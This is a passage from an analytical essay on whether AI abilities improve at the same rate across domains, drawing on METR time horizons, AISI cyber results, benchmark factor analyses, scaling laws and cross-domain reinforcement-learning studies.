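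Tesla's self-driving software made only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to cope, which could skew the data. METR also thinks that Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a driver, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data METR would need. The best self-driving systems may therefore have improved at a different rate. Tesla's slow growth is evidence against the idea that all of AI advances at one speed. But because its software isn't a frontier language model, we can infer little from it about whether the abilities of a model such as Claude or GPT all improve at the same speed.

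No domain in the sample was growing clearly more slowly than exponentially. In the notes to its time-horizon chart, METR later wrote that it had found similar exponential trends in other domains, with different absolute horizons. The trends are similar only in a loose sense, since their doubling times range from 3 to 20 months.

### A constant lag and a growing one

Suppose the horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter than the horizon for software, and both double every 4 months. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50), so computer use reaches each level about 23 months after software does. The lag would be 21 months if the computer-use horizon were 40 times shorter, and 27 months if it were 100 times shorter.

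The lag stays at 23 months as long as both domains double at the same rate. A domain that starts level but doubles only every 20 months falls further behind over time, as the table shows.

| Time from start | Same rate, 50 times shorter: ratio | Same rate: lag | Slower rate, level start: ratio | Slower rate: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 23 months | 1 | none |
| 1 year | 50 | 23 months | 5 | 10 months |
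| 2 years | 50 | 23 months | 28 | 19 months |
| 3 years | 50 | 23 months | 147 | 29 months |
| 5 years | 50 | 23 months | 4,096 | 48 months |

The slower-improving domain starts more than five doublings ahead of computer use, but computer use catches up in less than two and a half years and then pulls further ahead every month. The growth rate soon matters more than the current level for predicting when AI will master a skill.

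The 23-month lag depends on the doubling time. If both domains doubled every 7 months, the same factor of 50 would mean a lag of more than three years. The calculation also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found a stretch in software where doublings were easier. If computer use has a similar stretch, it could catch up for a while when models get there.

METR had data on almost no other domains with short time horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up, keep pace or stagnate. The time horizon for computer use would have to double about every two and a half months to catch up with software's within three years, if software's kept doubling every four months.

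METR suggested that even domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. A 2-minute horizon would grow to about 13 hours in five years if it doubled every 7 months, and to about 1,100 hours, or more than half a working year, if it doubled every 4 months. The prediction could therefore come true without the fastest growth rates METR observed, but only if growth continues.

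### The cybersecurity record

Several groups have since applied METR's method to cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives horizons at 80% success. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

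In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) looks back on an earlier series built from five benchmarks. The research firm Lyptus produced a third series, working with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Series | Success level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
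| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The recent estimates are close to each other and to the estimate for software. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own figure of 4.7 months was fairly stable, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

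Joining the two series would be a mistake, however. Peters found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes in June 2025, and Lyptus found one of about 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out eight months later. A line through those two points would imply that the horizon doubles in less than two months, about three times as fast as in either series. Most of that difference must come from the different tasks and test conditions. Token limits alone make a big difference. According to The Decoder, the 3-hour figure assumes a budget of two million tokens, and a larger budget raised the horizon to 10.5 hours. That increase equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate.

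Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the 16-minute horizon of half a year earlier would have grown to about 40 minutes. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could no longer tell how far the horizon extended. AISI left open whether the two models marked a faster trend or a single jump.

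AISI has since relied more on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. Its hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no planted route of attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

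A model's success rate on one task can go from 0% to 100% with a modest gain in ability. A range is in effect one very long task, so a jump from no successes to only successes can look like an explosion even if the model improved modestly. Time and cost are easier to compare. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, but took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model was almost three times as fast at well under half the cost.

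The test also favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI wrote that it had no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow down (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Neither body reported a new doubling time, because Zero Energy can't provide one.

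### Other benchmarks up to late 2026

Most benchmarks don't record how long their tasks take humans, so their results are reported as percentages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) reviews cases in which models overtook experts, and R&D World summarises newer figures from the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. The table combines some of these with results from AISI and Epoch AI's FrontierMath.

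| Test | Earlier best result | Later best result | Change in the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate science questions | 39% (late 2023) | 93% (2025) | Human baselines differ: 65% and 81% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points (2024) | 35 of 42 points (2025) | New problems every year |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | about 5% (July 2025) | about 98% (September 2026) | From 50 problems to 43, after corrections |
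| AISI's expert-level cyber tasks | 0% (before April 2025) | 73% (Mythos Preview, 2026) | None reported |

All four scores rose quickly, but none shows exponential growth. The cyber score rose from zero to 73%, which can't be described as repeated doubling because doubling zero gives zero. GPT-6 Astra scored so high on FrontierMath Tier 4 that later models can barely improve on it, however much better they are at mathematics. A growth rate calculated from such scores depends mostly on how close the first and last scores are to the bottom and top of the scale.

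The 7-point gain in Olympiad scores understates the progress. Google DeepMind's 2024 systems needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and then took days of computing. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

Models can also be at different stages in neighbouring subjects. AISI has its own sets of questions in biology and chemistry, on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% and 48% respectively. AISI reported that models had far surpassed the experts in biology while chemistry was "fast catching up". Part of this gap comes from the difference in expert scores, since a model that scored 45% on both sets would be above the experts in biology but below them in chemistry.

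At the other end are tasks on which the AI Index still found large gaps.

| Task | Best AI result in the 2026 AI Index | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading analogue clocks (ClockBench) | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| Answering questions about research papers (PaperArena) | 38.8% | 83.5% (PhD experts) |
| Replicating astrophysics papers (ReplicationBench) | below 20% | – |
| Questions on Earth observation | 33% | – |
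| Real household tasks, done by robots | 12% | – |

These results are older than GPT-6 Astra and other models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. Each row also gives a result for only one date, which doesn't show the rate of improvement. Household robots scored 12%, so they had a long way to go, but they could have doubled their score to 12% in the previous year or made no progress for five years. METR did include a robotics benchmark, RLBench, in its data, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes an OECD paper that projects task horizons for robotics alongside science, software and web navigation. The OECD presents its projections as illustrations, not predictions.

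### Whether the profile is becoming smoother

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a model's standings across a set of abilities, each in standard deviations from the human average, its jaggedness profile. They suggest cutting off extreme values, for example at 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill such as arithmetic doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of those standings:

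J = √( (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Here *zᵢ* is the model's standing on task *i*, *z̄* is its average standing and *N* is the number of tasks. *J* is zero if the model is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them.

With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between them. In the worked example, which uses a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles, *J* fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro.

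I doubt that the newer model really is smoother, because both tests have a maximum score. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human experts' average on the contest and 1.57 above the human average on the puzzles, so any model that gets everything right has a *J* of 0.47. The index therefore approaches 0.47 as models near perfect scores, even if their mathematical ability is improving much faster than their visual reasoning. Cutting off values at 3 has the same effect on harder tests, where a model 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 10 above them at another would count as perfectly smooth.

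The choice of tasks matters as much as the formula. Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to choose them. The first is a profile of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, which needs only ten to twenty categories, but a high score may not carry over to real work. The second is practical skills, which are closer to what users care about but far too numerous, with about 14,000 on one European list. The third is what people use AI for, but this changes as the models do and so lags behind them.

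Even a good profile would not show uneven performance within a category. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. R&D World reports that 42 of 53 models answered that one should walk, even though the car has to get there too. Most of those 42 could have solved much harder problems that a profile would probably also label reasoning.

Whether unevenness is shrinking depends on how one measures it. In percentage scores it usually shrinks, because the leading skill reaches its ceiling while the others keep rising. In METR's time horizons, the ratio between software and computer use was roughly constant, while the ratio between software and Tesla's driving was growing. I don't think the evidence supports a general answer. A falling *J* could show that models' strengths are becoming more like people's only if the tests left plenty of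 room for higher scores.

### Which domains have benchmarks at all

METR found no domain that was clearly improving more slowly than exponentially, but its nine benchmarks may have missed some. If one domain in five were improving more slowly than exponentially, nine benchmarks drawn at random from all kinds of work would include none of the slow domains about 13% of the time, and METR's were not drawn at random. Several of the nine also test similar skills, so they cover fewer than nine independent domains.

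The choice of benchmarks was also far from random. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easier to train models on them. It finds it plausible that researchers build benchmarks mainly in domains where they expect progress within months. If so, a study of benchmarks would show fast progress nearly everywhere, because few benchmarks would exist for domains where models weren't improving.

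Scoring takes much longer in some fields. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave the example of drug discovery, where proving that a new drug works can take months or years of laboratory tests. Nobody can run hundreds of such tasks for every new model, so researchers tend to use tasks that are easier to score. For example, R&D World cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

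The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and METR notes that its benchmarks leave out most of their key skills. Managers have to judge people, settle disputes and take responsibility for decisions that may take years to play out. Nurses do much of their work with their hands. Neither occupation has a measure of AI progress comparable to the 50% time horizon.

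The choice of which tasks to measure can also make AI look better than it is at a single moment. Ho repeats an example from his colleague Tamay Besiroglu: if time horizons were measured on chess, computers of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days. People regard chess, Go and poker all as games of skill, but computers were superhuman at chess by 1997, while AI did not overtake the best players at Go until 2016 or at poker until 2017 to 2019. A forecaster who used chess to represent thinking in general would have been badly wrong about the next twenty years.

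Self-driving was METR's only series based on everyday use instead of a benchmark, and it improved the slowest. One example can't show whether driving is unusually slow or whether progress is generally slower outside benchmarks. METR also doesn't know whether real tasks are harder than benchmark tasks by a constant factor, which would only delay their automation, or whether AI also improves at them more slowly. METR considers the last skills to be automated the most important to measure for predicting when AI could take over a whole occupation, but its sample includes very few skills that might be among them.

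## Whether one general ability lies behind benchmark scores

METR's nine benchmarks leave out most kinds of work. Forecasters could still predict progress in the missing skills if one general ability lay behind all skills, because progress in software would then be a sign of progress everywhere. Researchers look for such an ability by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. The models usually do, but this is weak evidence of how fast each skill is improving.

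### How closely benchmarks agree

Rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. Rank the models from best to worst on each benchmark, take the difference *d* between each model's two positions, and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose two benchmarks rank five models the same way, except that the third-best model on the first benchmark comes top on the second and pushes two others down a place. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

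Real benchmarks correlate about that closely. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on one mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch AI compared ranks instead of scores because saturation pushes the top scores close together but mostly preserves their order.

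Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. With five models, random rankings would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the correlation for any one pair is weak evidence. The median over all 136 pairs is more reliable.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis summarises all these correlations at once. The analyst first rescales every benchmark to have the same average and the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. If *K* benchmarks all have a correlation of *r* with each other, the first component's share of the total variation is

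share = (1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, that comes to 81%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a first component that accounts for about half of the variation in the data behind Epoch's capabilities index. Every benchmark has a positive and fairly similar weight in this component, so a model scores high on it by doing well on nearly all of them. Such a component is often called a general factor.

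The second component was barely larger than random data would be expected to produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions on its own, but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

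A larger study, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), found a similar pattern in scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, although 77% of the possible scores were missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and found that two dimensions predicted them best. The first was general capability. Four of the top five models on the second were Claude models, but this dimension contrasted coding and long documents with web search and contest mathematics, so it was not quite the same "Claudiness".

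The general factor is useful for predicting benchmark scores. Given five scores for a newly released model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict its other scores with a median error of about 5 points.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the forecasts would differ, because in a contingent world a skill would stop improving if developers stopped investing in it. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

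### Did the general factor rise and fall?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor changes over time. The study covers 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the scores missing. Among the 19 models with scores on all five of the main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% typically in human intelligence tests.

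Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The "rise" and "fall" in the title are the increase to 92% and the later decline. Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories first took the same approach, using larger models and more data, then began to specialise in areas such as reasoning and tool use.

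The first and last rows contain too few models to support this interpretation. If scores on four benchmarks were random, the first component would still explain about 72% of the variance on average with three models, and roughly 60% with four. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a statistical test.

The fall from 92% to 80% has better support, and on five benchmarks the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that general progress over time can't explain this, because the models within each period came out only months apart. But the earlier period lasted about a year and the later one about half a year, so the earlier models had more time to grow apart through general progress. Saturation may also have contributed by shrinking the differences between later models on these old benchmarks.

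The samples are small even here. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 in the earlier period to 0.73 in the later one, but a single correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.98, which includes 0.73. When Krakauer added models one by one instead of separating the periods, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%. A comparison with shuffled data never confirmed a second factor. The general factor may have weakened in 2024, but these data can't establish that it did.

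When Krakauer also removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs between skills, but removing the common part from five almost equally weighted benchmarks forces the average to about −1/4, because each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. The individual correlations are more informative. Contest mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53).

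### Perfect correlation, unequal growth

Even a perfect correlation between two skills wouldn't show that they grow at the same rate. If a company releases a model every 4 months, both skills could improve with every release even though one doubles every 4 months and the other every 20.

| Release | Month | Fast skill | Slow skill | Fast ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
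| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.32 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 1.52 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 1.74 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 20 | 32 | 2.00 | 16 |

Each release is better than all previous ones at both skills, so ranking the models by either skill gives the same order, and the rank correlation is 1. Yet the ratio between the skills will grow without limit if the trends continue.

Principal component analysis doesn't reveal the difference either, because rescaling both skills to the same spread removes the difference in growth. The first component would account for 97% of the variation in this table, or 100% after taking logarithms.

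Krakauer's data show that gains can be uneven across benchmarks even when there is a strong general factor. On the five benchmarks where the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, the average yearly gain ranged from 9 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 34 on MATH, a set of contest math problems. MMLU scores had less room to rise, which may explain part of the difference.

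Skills can also improve at the same rate without being correlated across models. If one company specialised in law and another in programming, the best performance in each field could double every four months, even though the model that was better at law was worse at programming.

A general factor therefore supports the claim that better models tend to be better at most things, but not that their abilities improve at equal rates.

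### Adding people to the comparison

Comparing models only with each other also hides how far each skill is from human level. Average people score 77% on the ARC-AGI puzzles and almost 100% on VPCT, a simple visual test. On the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from other fields score only 22%, slightly below random guessing. Many models do well on the science questions but badly on the puzzles, and a single number for ability can't reproduce both results.

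A version of Epoch AI's index from August 2026 therefore gives every model four abilities instead of one. It includes groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. In simplified form, the expected score is

score = g + (1 − g)·σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each *θ* is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each *a* is the benchmark's weight on that ability. The term *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *g* is the score from guessing. Because the equation adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

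| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, because recent models have no scores |

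The single index does not show these differences. The best models had already overtaken experts in scientific knowledge, but if recent trends continued, they would not match them in fluid intelligence until spring 2027. Breadth of recall also explains much of their lead in science. Chemists with doctorates answered only 43% of one set of chemistry questions correctly, and no individual knows the whole field as thoroughly as a model trained on its literature.

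These results depend on strong assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores were available. The method assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family usually improves on the last. The second assumption favours joint improvement, so the rising trends in the first three abilities are weak evidence that abilities rise together. Older question answering has no usable trend, because recent models have no scores on it. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were below the average person in fluid intelligence. Even so, four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one did.

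### Why studies disagree about the number of abilities

The ADeLe Team, which has developed its own method for measuring AI capabilities, objects to using principal component analysis and the related factor analysis to look for abilities. These methods can find only abilities in which the test-takers differ, so a skill that nearly all models of one generation have, or nearly all lack, will not appear as a factor. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months. The methods also need benchmarks that cover a wide range of abilities, which few collections do.

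Earlier studies found one, two or three factors behind benchmark scores, and newer ones have not settled the number. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation, but kept three factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. A new benchmark that resembles the old ones will strengthen the general factor without showing that models have become more general.

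The ADeLe Team also considers it inconsistent to believe that models have only one to three abilities and that they are jagged. But both can be true, because jaggedness is relative to people, while a general factor describes how models differ from each other. If every model were very good at algebra and very bad at reading clocks, all of them would be jagged, but they could still differ from each other in only one respect.

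The team instead defines 18 capabilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and rates how much of each a task requires. A model's profile then shows how demanding a task it can handle for each capability, and doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample. The team tested the method on 15 models, none newer than early 2025. The method was given pairs of tasks of unfamiliar kinds, one that a model had solved and one that it had failed, and gave the solved task the higher chance of success about 80% of the time.

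### What a sounder test would hold fixed

Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated in children aged 2 to 12 because both increase with age. The same problem arises when comparing the benchmark scores of AI models released years apart. As Epoch AI notes, its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

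Model size can have a similar effect. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is often a proxy for size. Three studies have tried to remove the influence of release date or size. Their measures differ, so only the change within each row of the table is meaningful.

| Study | Influence removed | Measure | Before | After |
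|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The general factor becomes weaker but does not disappear, so time and size do not fully explain it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. It used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 of its benchmarks, and one organisation ran every test with the same harness. The drop of 14.9 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. Some configurations were the same model with different settings, and when Zhu kept only one per model, the drop was 24 points.

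Zhu's statistical test found only one factor. Yet with the best-fitting prediction methods, three factors predicted scores on benchmarks of paid work slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. With other methods, the single average predicted scores better. One number therefore contains most of the information about how models differ, but probably not all.

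A sounder test for a general ability would compare models of similar size and, as Zhu recommends, from one release window. It would include each model once and use the same harness and computing budget for all of them. The benchmarks should cover many kinds of work and leave room for higher scores.

To test whether all domains improve at the same rate, researchers would instead give the same tasks to old and new models under identical conditions, measure performance in a natural unit such as hours of work, and fit a separate line for each domain on a logarithmic scale, as METR does for its own tasks. If the rates are equal, every line will have the same slope. Existing leaderboards can't settle this because, as Zhu points out, they don't provide results for older and newer models tested at the same time under the same conditions.

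## What training improves broadly and what it improves only locally

If one underlying ability determined every benchmark score, training a model on mathematics alone would also make it better at programming, planning and conversation. Leaderboards can't show whether this happens, because developers train each new model on many things at once. Researchers can check by training a model on one domain and testing it on others before and after. The results depend on the stage of training, since the first stage is very broad and later stages can be narrow.

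### Pre-training and the scaling law

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The text includes recipes, proofs, court rulings and computer programs, so one training run improves many abilities. This is probably the best reason to expect AI abilities to improve together.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that prediction loss falls very regularly as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. (Amodei was one of the researchers.) The simplest form of the law is

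L = a · C^(−α)

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *a* is a constant, and *α* sets how quickly the loss falls. *L* is the reducible loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds a floor. More computing power can't lower that floor, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word that people write.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that *α* is small in many language-model experiments, so large increases in computing power reduce loss only modestly. If *α* is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. A hundred times the computing power lowers it by 21%, and halving it takes about a million times the computing power.

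Steady gains along this curve therefore need exponentially growing inputs. A lab that quadrupled its training compute every year would take ten years to halve its reducible loss. If its budget stopped growing, it would stop improving through added compute. Funding has continued so far, though Anthropic's revenue and share sale don't show how much computing power goes into training.

The law also applies only to a fixed training method. Better methods or better data can lower the loss without more computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local description because its slope differs between experimental conditions.

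### What the average loss hides

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a skill affects one token in a thousand, and those tokens are about as hard to predict as the rest. Halving the loss on those tokens would lower the average by only 0.05%. The average could also fall for years without any improvement in that skill.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the same pattern in benchmark results. Averages over many tasks follow smooth curves, while individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

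Task scores that don't follow the simple formula may still be predictable in other ways. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, 44% less than that of the usual logistic formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pre-training data stay the same. But developers change their data between models, so loss is less useful for forecasting across several generations.

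Skills also differ in what they need from a larger budget. The cost of a training run, in arithmetic operations, is roughly

C ≈ 6 · p · t

where *p* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *t* is the number of training tokens. The same budget can pay for a model with 500 million parameters and 2 billion tokens of text, or for one twice as large with half the text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best split at nine budgets, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. Knowledge questions favoured more parameters, while programming favoured more text.

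The training text contained about three times as much factual material as code, which might have explained why knowledge questions needed larger models than programming did. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual material from 22% to 85%, at the smallest compute budget. The best split between model size and amount of training text changed, but knowledge questions still needed larger models when the shares were equal. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. Adding code also improved the loss on programming more than moving up to the next compute budget did.

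These experiments show that no single combination of model size and text mixture is best for every skill. The models were small, though, and the experiments don't show which skill improves faster.

### Scores that fall as models grow

Larger models do worse on some tasks, an effect researchers call inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of hindsight neglect, a test in which the model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is bad even if it happens to win. The model first sees several correctly answered examples, but in all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost. Models scored at about chance until their training reached roughly 10²² operations, then fell below chance. The larger models were better at picking up the misleading pattern in the examples, that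 a bet was worth taking if it won.

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on only a minority of problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports this inverse scaling on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark, or 115 problems in total. Small models got 66.1% of these right and large models got 41.5%. The gap is large partly because the comparison includes only problems on which larger models did worse.

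*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text, and examines 375 cases in which the smaller of two models had done better. When both models reasoned step by step before answering, the larger one still did clearly worse in 96 cases but did better in 101. Reasoning therefore removed much of the larger models' disadvantage, although some of the reversals may be chance. These exceptions refute the claim that every score rises with size, but they are too few to cast much doubt on broad improvement from pre-training.

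### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

After pre-training, developers teach models to solve problems by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check decides the reward. A common version works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, for example 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
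3. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.
5. The process repeats with new problems.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, give the formula for the third step:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

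*R* is the attempt's reward, and *A* determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages that attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The method therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve, a reliable check, and many attempts. Even an academic training run uses 1.6 million attempts if it has 200 rounds of 512 problems with 16 attempts each. Mathematics and programming suit the method well because a computer can compare a number with the known answer or run code and test it. Business strategy and drug discovery have no such quick check.

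Cheng, Hao and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they built training problems for six domains (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025). They could check mathematics, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do) by matching answers, and code by running it. For science, they needed a second AI model to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer. After removing duplicates and unsuitable problems, they kept 54,400 of about 162,000 mathematics problems but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions. They filtered science more strictly because both its questions and its grader were less reliable.

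### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other domains. The training method seemed to matter most. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities more often than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

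Researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score on programming problems from 29.7% to 40.6%, while training it to imitate a stronger model lowered that score to 21.9%. Imitation also lowered its score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later trained the same base model and one of Google's Gemma models on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The table shows the scores before and after reinforcement learning.

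| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
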